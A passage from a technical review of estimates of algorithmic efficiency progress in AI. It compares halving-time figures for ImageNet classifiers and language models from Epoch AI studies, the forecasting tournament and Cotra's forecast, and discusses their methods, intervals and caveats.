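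Much of the difference on algorithms arises because the forecasters were predicting progress on ImageNet over six years, whereas Cotra was predicting progress towards a transformative model over 75 years and had deliberately slowed the ImageNet rate. Hadshar multiplied the forecasters' halving time of 1.6 years by the estimated adjustment of 1.7 and got 2.7 years, well inside Cotra's range. So the two forecasts roughly agree about image classifiers, and the tournament doesn't independently test whether Cotra was right to adjust the rate.

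Some of the forecasters' arguments were also about the benchmark itself. One team extrapolated the trend of 44x in seven years and got a total gain of about 380x by 2024 and 9,800x by 2030, which implies a halving time of about 15 months between those dates. Forecasters who expected smaller gains pointed out that developers were concentrating on very large models, that learning to classify images might require a minimum amount of compute, and that nobody had been submitting new results to OpenAI's public list. If researchers lose interest in a benchmark, its record can stop improving while training methods keep getting better, so a low forecast for ImageNet is weak evidence of slow progress elsewhere.

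The superforecasters' forecasts implied a lopsided range of halving times, from 1.5 years for the optimistic forecasts to 3.4 years for the pessimistic ones. They may have considered faster progress possible despite the narrow gap between 1.5 and 1.6 years, which could partly reflect how Hadshar calculated the rate. Hadshar compared optimistic forecasts for 2030 with optimistic forecasts for 2024, and a high starting value makes the growth after 2024 look slower. A forecaster who expected rapid gains before 2024 and steady ones afterwards would appear to expect only a moderate rate.

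*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives answers to the same question in terms of yearly growth. The experts' range was 0.15 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, or halving times of about 24 to 16 months. The superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.2, or about 40 to 18 months. There is no strong reason to prefer either group's figures, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

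Both the report and the tournament relied heavily on the same six image classifiers. The forecasters made their last updates on October 31, 2022. That December, Epoch AI published its estimate of a nine-month halving time, based on a much larger set of models.

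## Statistical estimates for image classifiers

The nine-month halving time comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). The two Epoch AI researchers fitted a formula to published results for 124 image classifiers instead of training any models. They chose this approach because they thought Hernandez and Brown's answer depended too heavily on the accuracy threshold.

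### Easy and hard thresholds

Suppose an old design reaches 60% accuracy with 1 unit of compute and 74% with 100 units, but never exceeds 75%. A new design, published four years later, reaches 60% with half a unit and 74% with 5 units. At a threshold of 60%, the new design is twice as efficient, which implies a halving time of 48 months. At 74%, it is 20 times as efficient, which implies a halving time of about 11 months. At 80%, the ratio is undefined because the old design can't reach that accuracy with any amount of compute.

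Algorithmic gains look small at an easy threshold because the old design can reach it with a little extra compute. Near the old design's limit, extra compute achieves very little, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to better algorithms.

Another reason Erdil and Besiroglu avoided retraining is that some methods only help at a large scale. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on a small neural network from 1989. By adding modern techniques, Karpathy cut its error rate by more than half without using more compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a type of network that does very well at large scale, performed poorly with the 1989 network's compute. So Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to judge each design by the results its developers published, at the scale those developers had chosen.

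### Fitting a formula to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). The extended dataset has 124 models, from AlexNet in 2012 to ViT-e, a very large Vision Transformer, in 2022. They took at most three models from any paper and excluded re-implementations of older models and models found by architecture search. The last rule excludes EfficientNet, on which Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain depends.

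For each model, they recorded the date, the training compute, the number of training pictures and the top-1 accuracy, which is the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is right. They then fitted this formula:

σ⁻¹(P) = σ⁻¹(σ(C) × σ(D)) + ε

P is the accuracy and ε is random scatter. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ⁻¹ reverses it. Without the scatter, accuracy is simply σ(C) × σ(D), where C is a score for compute and D is a score for data. A low score on either one holds accuracy down. With the fitted values filled in, the scores are:

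C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The formula expresses compute and data as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The predicted accuracy is then 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%.

The year terms represent algorithmic progress. When accuracy is high, the formula behaves much like the scaling law for language models given earlier, with one part of the error due to limited compute and another due to limited data. Each year of progress shrinks the compute part by about 15%, and doubling the compute shrinks it by about 10%. A year of progress is therefore worth about one and a half doublings of compute, and the halving time is:

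T = ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Newer models tend to use more training compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of publication date. The fit depends on models that break this pattern, such as two from different years that used similar compute, or two from the same year that used very different amounts.

### Nine months against sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the dataset and refitting the formula to each. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The average is longer than the 8 months above because the results are lopsided, with some samples giving much longer halving times.

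The 16-month figure is inside this interval, and they call the two estimates consistent. They are, but the interval is wide enough to fit very different histories, since its ends correspond to yearly efficiency gains of about 10x and 1.4x. Over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet, a halving time of 8.95 months implies a gain of about 670x, compared with the 44x that Hernandez and Brown measured. The 16-month figure also falls just outside a narrower interval. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses the estimate, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval whose slow end is 0.244, or a halving time of about 15 months.

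The 95% interval also includes a halving time of 24 months, the fast end of Cotra's range. The study alone makes a halving time that long look unlikely for image classifiers but doesn't rule it out.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought their figure was shorter partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold. To show how much the threshold matters, they calculated the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy:

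| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They conclude that the choice of threshold can change the estimate by about a factor of ten, but nearly all of that variation comes from the 88% row. With the fitted values above, 2012 methods trained on AlexNet's pictures level off at about 86% accuracy. No amount of compute would get them to 88%, so that row's halving time of 0.67 months is hardly a meaningful rate of progress. Between thresholds of 60% and 80%, the halving time changes by only about a month.

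The accuracy threshold explains little of the gap between 9 and 16 months. At 60%, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, the fitted formula gives a halving time of under 8 months. Hernandez and Brown also found no faster progress in a rough check at a higher accuracy, where they reported a halving time of 17 months.

The halving times in the table vary with the threshold only because of the 0.019 in the formula's data score, which represents better use of data over time. That estimate is weak, since zero is well inside its confidence interval. If it were zero, the halving time would be about 8 months at every threshold.

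Astral Codex Ten uses the tenfold variation to explain why Cotra's rate was too slow. It argues that AlexNet was an easy task, while advancing the frontier of AI is a hard one with more room for improvement. That may be true of frontier AI, but these figures are poor evidence for it because they compare different scores on the same test, and the variation is small until the formula reaches its limit.

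Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that Hernandez and Brown missed improvements in the software libraries that run neural networks on chips. Re-implementing an old model with modern libraries gives it those improvements too, which makes later progress look smaller. However, both studies counted operations, which a faster library usually doesn't reduce.

Library improvements could still have affected the nine-month figure through the compute estimates. For some models, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the number of operations from the training time and the chips' peak speed, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of that peak. If better libraries let chips run closer to peak speed when training newer models, this method would undercount those models' operations and make their algorithms look more efficient than they were.

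Re-implementing an old model can reduce the number of operations it needs to train. Hernandez and Brown believed that their version of AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original. If AlexNet learns faster than it did in 2012, later models show a smaller improvement over it, and the measured halving time is longer. They didn't estimate the size of this effect.

An earlier calculation by Thompson and colleagues also suggests a halving time shorter than 16 months. They related the error rates of 51 ImageNet models to compute and added a time trend. Three years of better algorithms were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which implies a halving time of about 11 months. But their measure of compute was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, not total training compute. And because Erdil and Besiroglu built on the same dataset,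 the two results are not independent.

### Better use of compute and better use of data

An algorithm can improve accuracy by getting more out of each operation or by learning more from each picture. Erdil and Besiroglu included a year term in both scores to separate these effects. They estimate that better algorithms were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.7 each year and data by about 1.5. They report these as continuously compounded rates of 101% and 38% a year. As an ordinary percentage, 101% would mean that efficiency only doubled each year.

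The data estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a yearly loss of more than a third to a gain of almost 4x. One of the paper's authors explained why in replies to readers of Epoch AI's summary. More than half of the models trained on exactly the same pictures, so the data varied little between models. Most of the others trained first on a larger, different collection and then on ImageNet, which isn't the same as having more ImageNet pictures. The study is good evidence that algorithms made better use of compute, but much weaker evidence that their use of data barely improved.

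The data score also measures only the number of pictures. If a later developer used a better-chosen collection of the same size, the improvement would appear in the year terms and be counted as algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by training every model on the same pictures.

### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms, compute and data. The answer depends on the order in which the changes are made, because the formula isn't a simple sum. Take a model from 2018 that uses 100 times AlexNet's compute and the same number of pictures. The fitted formula gives these accuracies:

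| | AlexNet's compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithms | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| 2018 algorithms | 75.1% | 80.7% |

The total gain is 20 points. If compute increases first, it adds 10.5 points and better algorithms then add 9.5. If algorithms improve first, they add 14.4 points and compute then adds 5.6. Neither order is more correct.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, settle this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here algorithms get about 12 of the 20 points, or 60%, and compute gets the other 8. With data included there are three factors and six possible orders, but the method is the same. Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to pairs of well-known models, including these:

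| Older and newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
| AlexNet, ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50, ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Across all the pairs of models compared, algorithms account for about 25% to 70% of the improvement. The paper gives compute's share as 30% to 55%, although the highest share among the pairs it lists is 50%. Data accounts for 12% to 28% where the newer model trained on more pictures. Epoch AI's summary of the paper rounds the overall split to 45% for algorithms, 45% for compute and 10% for data.

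Algorithms have a smaller share in the later comparisons because developers were increasing compute and data so quickly. ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, for example, are only about three years apart, but BiT-L was trained on far more images. The smaller share is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed down, because the formula has a constant rate of progress built in and can't detect a slowdown.

Erdil and Besiroglu further divide the algorithms' share into better use of compute and better use of data. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better use of compute accounts for 59.7% of the total improvement and better use of data for 5.2%. Across all pairs of models, the contribution from better use of compute is between 4 and 11 times that from better use of data. These shares are calculated from the same fitted formula, so its uncertainty about data also applies to them.

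### Uncontrolled comparisons and an assumed trend

Using 124 published models instead of 16 retrained ones covers much more of the field but gives up control over the comparison. The models differ in training recipe and data as well as design, and the researchers who published them chose which results to report. Most papers don't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it. Even AlexNet's compute is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, while Hernandez and Brown counted 2.7 × 10^17 for their version of the model.

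The result also depends on the formula, particularly its assumption that efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate. Estimating a separate rate for each year would have avoided this assumption, but there were too few models from the early years. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding from their work that the rate of progress was constant.

Even with a constant rate, the dataset was barely large enough. Very different sets of values could fit the data almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the bootstrap samples the fit switched to one of these alternatives. Without a penalty on large values, the estimates for the effect of data were also sometimes unrealistic. The fit therefore includes a mild penalty that pulls the values towards zero, with its strength chosen by testing how well the formula predicted models left out of the fit.

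They also assumed that better algorithms can fully substitute for compute, but a very efficient method might be of little use with very little compute. The author who replied to readers said the data couldn't test this assumption because developers rarely train models with unusual combinations of compute and algorithms. The author also warned against using the formula to predict how such models would perform.

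The same author doubted that the nine-month figure would apply to much more general AI systems. Some techniques raise accuracy on ImageNet without helping elsewhere. In one experiment, training classifiers to resist deliberately misleading pictures lowered their ImageNet accuracy but made them better at other image tasks after further training. The author thought an adjustment like Cotra's was warranted, partly for this reason and partly for Cotra's reason that researchers can't test ideas directly on a transformative model. But the author called Cotra's adjustment "not very principled" and advised against using a rate of roughly one doubling a year to forecast timelines.

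## The eight-month estimate for language models

Language models are closer than image classifiers to the systems in Cotra's forecast, because Cotra assumed that developers would scale up existing designs such as the Transformer. The best-known halving time for them, about 8 months, comes from Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu. They fitted a formula to published results, much as the image study did. They released a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. The headline figure is about 8 months in both, but the estimates behind it changed, and the revised interval is much wider.

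### The models and the tests

A long-run estimate needs a test that researchers used from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues chose three standard text collections: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Both WikiText collections come from Wikipedia and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has far more training text.

A model's score is its perplexity on the test text, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word) is, on average, the same as if there were 20 equally likely options.

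The researchers gathered more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 of these themselves. They kept the models whose perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text they knew, which left about 231. Of these, 103 were Transformers. Most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The researchers left out models that look up text in a database and models trained to imitate a larger one, because they expected these to scale differently.

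Some papers report many similar models, and one supplied 14. Treating those as 14 independent pieces of evidence would make the result look more certain than it is, so the main fit includes at most three models per paper. This limit removed about 50 more models.

### Adding the date to the scaling law

The method starts from the scaling law introduced earlier:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D, whatever the date. To bring in the date, Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data. They replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially:

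N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference date. The yearly growth rates a and b measure progress in the use of parameters and of data. With the effective amounts in place of N and D, the scaling law becomes:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

Each year of progress therefore shrinks the parameter term and the data term by fixed percentages. The fit estimates α and β from how loss varies with model size and data, and the products αa and βb from how loss varies with the date. Dividing these products by α and β gives a and b.

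Effective parameters double when a × T equals ln 2, so their doubling time is T_N = ln 2 / a. For effective data it is T_D = ln 2 / b. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b, and its doubling time T_C follows from:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

In the preprint, the fitted values for parameters are α = 0.068 and αa = 0.004, and those for data are β = 0.040 and βb = 0.036.

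- a = 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.059 a year, so T_N = 11.8 years
- b = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 a year, so T_D = 0.77 years
- 1/T_C = 1/11.8 + 1/0.77 = 1.38 a year, so T_C = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

The published figure is 8.4 months. It differs slightly because it is the median over 100 bootstrap samples, whereas this calculation uses a single set of rounded values.

For example, a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens of text and published two years after the reference date, would perform as well as a model from the reference date with about 112 million parameters and 6 billion tokens. Its effective compute would be 6.8 times its physical compute, as expected after 24 months of progress with a halving time of 8.7 months.

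In this example nearly all the progress comes from better use of data, but the fit can't reliably separate that from better use of parameters. Bootstrap samples that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other, so their combined effect varies much less than either part. In the preprint, neither yearly term is statistically distinguishable from zero. Ho later wrote in a newsletter for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to better use of parameters.

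The researchers made two changes to the formula. They usually set E, the loss that no amount of scale can remove, to zero, because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data. They also gave each of the three tests its own A and B, since some texts are harder to predict than others.

### Ninety versions of the formula

There are many reasonable ways to add a date to a scaling law, and the estimated halving time could depend on the choice. Ho and colleagues considered fifteen forms. Some allow progress only in the use of parameters, or only in the use of data. Others give each test its own rate of progress, give Transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over time. The researchers combined each form with six strengths of the penalty that pulls fitted values towards zero, for a total of 90 specifications.

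They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to every language model except one, predicting the loss of that one, and repeating this for each model. A formula that has only fitted noise will predict the omitted models badly. The table gives the average squared error for several forms, each at its best penalty strength. The last three are not among the fifteen and are included for comparison.

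| Form of the formula | Error, preprint | Error, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: progress in both parameters and data | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Same, with a separate rate of progress for each test | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| Progress only in the use of data | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| Progress only in the use of parameters | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| No progress over time | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| No progress, but separate exponents for Transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
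| Total compute in place of parameters and data | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

Including the date lowers the error by about a quarter, which is good evidence that newer models do better than expected from their size and data alone. But cross-validation hardly distinguishes between the forms that include the date. A form that assigns all progress to data predicts about as well as one that assigns it all to parameters.

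The form with separate rates for each test had the lowest error in both the preprint and the revised version. Ho and colleagues preferred the simpler form because it gives a single halving time and, they judged, predicts essentially as well. That was clearly true in the preprint, but in the revised version the form with separate rates has an error about 10% lower than the simpler form's.

A still simpler form relates loss directly to total compute and gives halving times of only one to five months. Ho and colleagues rejected it because it ignores the balance between parameters and data. It implies that a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would match one with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. They also wrote that it predicts far worse than any other form, but only the prediction errors reported in the preprint support this. In the revised version, it predicts better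 than the two forms that assume no progress.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested whether better algorithms change the exponents, which would make gains larger or smaller at greater scale. A version of the formula in which all progress works this way predicted about as badly as one with no progress, and the paper concluded that the effect was negligible. The test may have been too weak to show that. In the formula, the exponent changes with the logarithm of the year. If that means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the exponent could barely change unless the fit gave the effect a very large coefficient.

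### What changed between the two versions

| | Preprint, March 2024 | Revised version, NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline halving time | about 8 months | about 8 months |
| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 months (95%) | 2 to 22 months (90%) |
| Preferred form | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several forms combined | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

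The 5 to 14 months in the preprint's abstract is the range for the preferred form of the formula, and it assumes that this form is right. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives the range for several forms combined, which also allows for doubt about the formula. This change accounts for most of the difference between the two intervals, so the difference doesn't mean that the data became much noisier.

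Ho and colleagues call the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix, but a 95% interval in the main text. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote about changes from the preprint gives wider ranges for the same estimates and lists them alongside the preprint's 95% intervals. The wider ranges are 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred form and 0.9 to 24.6 months for the combination. Elsewhere they give nearly the same range for the preferred form, 2.6 to 14.8 months, and state that it runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, which is a 95% interval.

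The estimates moved because the researchers rechecked their data and corrected errors, according to the appendix on the dataset. They didn't list the corrections, but noted that the shift was well within their original uncertainty. The preferred form's median halving time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, which raises the yearly efficiency gain from about 2.7x to 3.9x.

They also changed how they combined the forms. In the preprint, they pooled the ten specifications with the lowest errors. Going by the errors they list, those ten covered only five of the fifteen forms, with some forms appearing two or three times with different penalties. Near-copies of one formula tend to agree, so the pooled range understated the uncertainty about which formula to use. In the revised version, they pooled almost all the forms and used each only once, at its best penalty strength.

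Ho reported in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter that Parker Whitfill had found a bug in the code, but that correcting it made little difference to the numbers. The result was a gain of 3x a year (95% interval 1.5x to 64x), or a halving time of about 7.6 months (range 2 to 20 months). Whitfill's larger objection, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), is that developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

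The wider range includes Cotra's fastest rate, a halving every 24 months. The preprint's main interval ended well below 24 months, but the revised version's 95% interval for the combined formulas extends to 24.6 months. A rate as slow as Cotra's still looks unlikely, but ruling it out depends on trusting the preferred formula.

### How sensitive the estimate is

Ho and colleagues refitted the preferred form under several other assumptions. These are the median halving times in months:

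| Change to the preferred fit | Preprint | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Estimate E instead of setting it to zero | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Adjust for the size of the test's vocabulary | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Model the similarity between results from the same paper | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Count training text every time the model reads it | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Same, assuming one reading where the number is unknown | 9.1 | 1.7 |
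| Count repeated readings, but at a declining value | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Same, assuming one reading where the number is unknown | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The last four rows concern what counts as "training data". The main fit counts each piece of text once, but many developers train a model on the same text repeatedly, in a few cases 100 to 1,000 times. Counting every pass in full overstates the amount of data, because each pass helps less than the one before. Many papers don't report the number of passes, so the researchers had to either drop around 100 models or assume a single pass.

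The preprint described the result as robust to these choices, but the revised version called the estimates highly noisy. The 1.7-month figure has an interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months. A negative halving time would mean that efficiency was getting worse, so that fit doesn't establish any progress. Still, all the alternatives in the revised column give halving times shorter than 6.1 months, so the short estimate didn't come from picking the most favourable assumptions.

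The researchers also estimated halving times directly, by finding later models that matched a well-known model's score and tracking how much compute they used. In the revised version, these estimates were slower than eight months: 11.7 months for matching Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from 2019, and 16.6 months for matching a later model called ALiBi. In the preprint, the Megatron-LM figure was 14.9 months, while comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher, a 2021 model, gave 5.9 and 6.9 months. Each estimate comes from a line through a handful of models, which is why the researchers relied on the fitted formula. Still, the revised estimates are a reason to take the slower half of the interval seriously.

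Changes in how people run the tests could also look like progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better algorithms lowers perplexity by around 10%. In one older LSTM, switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30%, as much as three years of progress. Cleaning up the text differently changed another model's score by around 10%. Ho and colleagues argued that such differences were too small to produce a steady fall of 10% a year, and that models tested on the same collection mostly used similar vocabularies. These are fair reasons to doubt that the whole trend is an artefact, but a one-time switch could still have inflated it.

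Some of the gains may also come from longer context. Newer models can use more of the preceding text when they predict a token, and a rough calculation suggests that the resulting yearly drop in loss was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. The researchers didn't control for context length. Whether longer context should count as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, since developers needed new methods to make it practical.

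### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues calculated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023. They started from 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year. Later writers sometimes date the gain from 2012, including Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who tried to account for the figure with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

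The number is just the halving time compounded. Nine years is 108 months, so the total gain is 2^(108/T), with T in months:

| Halving time | Total gain in nine years | Origin of the halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months | about 7,400x | preprint, preferred form |
| 7.8 months | about 15,000x | preprint, combined forms |
| 7.5 months | about 22,000x | revised version, combined forms |
| 6.1 months | about 210,000x | revised version, preferred form |

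The gain of 22,000 exactly matches the revised version's halving time of 7.5 months, but it already appeared in the preprint, where the combined estimate was 7.8 months. With a halving time of 7.8 months, that gain takes about nine years and five months, so the researchers may have counted a slightly longer period.

Small differences in the halving time have a large effect on the total efficiency gain. The two estimates in the revised version are less than a month and a half apart, but the gains they imply over nine years differ tenfold. The wide interval gives no useful range for the total, since a halving time of 22.5 months gives a 28-fold gain and one of 1.7 months gives a gain of about 10^19. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the very short halving times but included them for transparency.

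No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. To observe a gain of 22,000x, researchers would need a 2014 model that used 22,000 times as much compute as a 2023 model with the same score. If the 2023 model used 10^19 FLOP, the older one would have needed about 2 × 10^23, close to what GPT-3 used in 2020. Nobody trained language models on that scale in 2014. Without such a pair, the figure depends on the formula holding far outside the range of actual comparisons, though the lack of a pair isn't evidence against the figure.

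Ho and colleagues cautioned that some newer methods may help only large models, and that some older designs, including the LSTM, can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scale. They said their work gives no compelling evidence that a tiny model trained with every modern technique could perform like a much larger one.

### The Transformer and the test for a speed-up

Like the image study's formula, this one can't detect a change in the rate of progress. To check for one, the researchers let the rate change once, at the start of a given year, and tested each year from 2016 to 2020. The median halving time was shorter after the cutoff in every case, by a large amount for 2017 but usually by a small amount for the other years.

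A real acceleration in 2017 is plausible because the Transformer appeared that year. But a lasting change should also show up fairly clearly with a cutoff in 2016 or 2018, since most models would still be assigned to the correct period. Data from before 2017 are sparse, and one of the five cutoffs tested may stand out by chance. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but added that their test could easily have missed a smaller one.

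The researchers measured the Transformer's contribution separately by letting the formula predict a lower loss for Transformers than for other designs of the same size, data and date. They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the other designs would need to reach the same loss. For training runs of 10^25 FLOP, the preprint estimated a gain of 7.2x (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x), and the revised estimate is 9.6x (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x). Either gain equals about three halvings, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

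The researchers tried to estimate the rate of progress without the Transformer, which supplied an estimated fifth of all the gains, measured in orders of magnitude. They fitted only the models that weren't Transformers, which left about half the data. The preprint's estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is too wide to show whether progress would have continued at the same pace.

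Better scaling laws contributed less, and the estimate of their contribution fell sharply in the revision. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Epoch AI's summary of the preprint credited this finding with 8 to 16 months of progress, which fits a gain of 2x to 4x. Ho and colleagues later put the gain at only 1.25x for models of GPT-2's scale and 1.6x for PaLM, a much larger Google model. At a halving time of 7.5 months, that is about two and a half to five months of progress.

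### More from compute than from algorithms

Ho and colleagues concluded that efficiency improved quickly but that physical compute contributed more. They cited earlier work showing that compute budgets had doubled about every six months, and put the total growth since 2014 at roughly a millionfold. These figures are inconsistent, since doubling every six months for nine years gives only about 260,000x, and their own chart shows 17 million. If the efficiency gain was 22,000x, the conclusion holds with any of the three totals. Measured in orders of magnitude, physical compute then accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute with the lowest total and 62% with the highest.

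The conclusion that physical compute contributed more than efficiency is less secure if the efficiency gain was larger. In the revised version, the preferred form's halving time is 6.1 months, almost the same as the six-month doubling time for physical compute. At those rates the two would have contributed about equally.

The researchers therefore also used Shapley values, which in the image study divided the credit between pairs of models, to split up the improvement in predicted perplexity. These are some of the revised results:

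| Older and newer model | Larger models and more data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012), LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012), GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016), GPT-3 | 90% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018), GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018), Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Across all the pairs, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5% to 40% to algorithms. They describe these shares as illustrative, since the shares come from single best-fit values without error bars. The shares also depend on which models are compared. For example, GPT-2 was much larger than the Transformer in the table but came out only about a year later, so algorithms had little time to improve.

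The algorithms' share is generally smaller in the later pairs. Besiroglu told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that this was most likely because compute grew faster while algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate. The speed-up test supports this, since it showed no slowdown after the Transformer. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who was not involved in the study, expected compute to remain the larger contributor as long as budgets grew at least fourfold a year. If spending slowed, algorithms could contribute more than compute.

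### What the estimate covers

About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The top of that range is below the compute used to train GPT-3 and nine orders of magnitude below 10^31 FLOP, the median of Cotra's lowest neural network anchor. Applying the rate to the biological anchors forecast therefore assumes that progress measured on fairly small models also holds for far larger ones.

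The study also measures only how well models predict text. Ho told MIT CSAIL that the approach "doesn't measure algorithmic progress on downstream tasks like coding and math problems", which developers can tune models to perform. Models that predict text better generally also do better on such tasks, but the compute needed for the two could fall at different rates.

Finally, the halving time covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. It excludes post-training, such as fine-tuning, and techniques like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These can greatly improve a finished model with little extra training compute, so overall efficiency on practical tasks may have improved faster than the estimate suggests. The data end in 2023, before developers began devoting much of their effort to training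 models to reason.

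## Estimates from models released since 2023

Three studies from late 2025 use benchmark scores instead of text prediction to estimate efficiency gains, and they include models released since 2023. Their main estimates range from about 3.5x to 60x a year, equivalent to halving times of about seven months and two months.

### What text prediction leaves out

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' loss before post-training, a measure of how well they predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic released its own record in December. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. For example, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss on a test of predicting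 code, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

A curve of loss against date can't supply a halving time either, because it doesn't show how much training compute each model used.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses downloadable reasoning models to measure how much capability progress is not captured by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all downloadable models (95% interval 35% to 75%). A study that used perplexity alone would record no progress among those models.

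Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, do register such gains. But a single benchmark is useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, and weak models may get nearly everything wrong. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale. They fitted this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

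C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-shaped function from the image study, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, and the highest capability estimate rose by about 0.55 a year.

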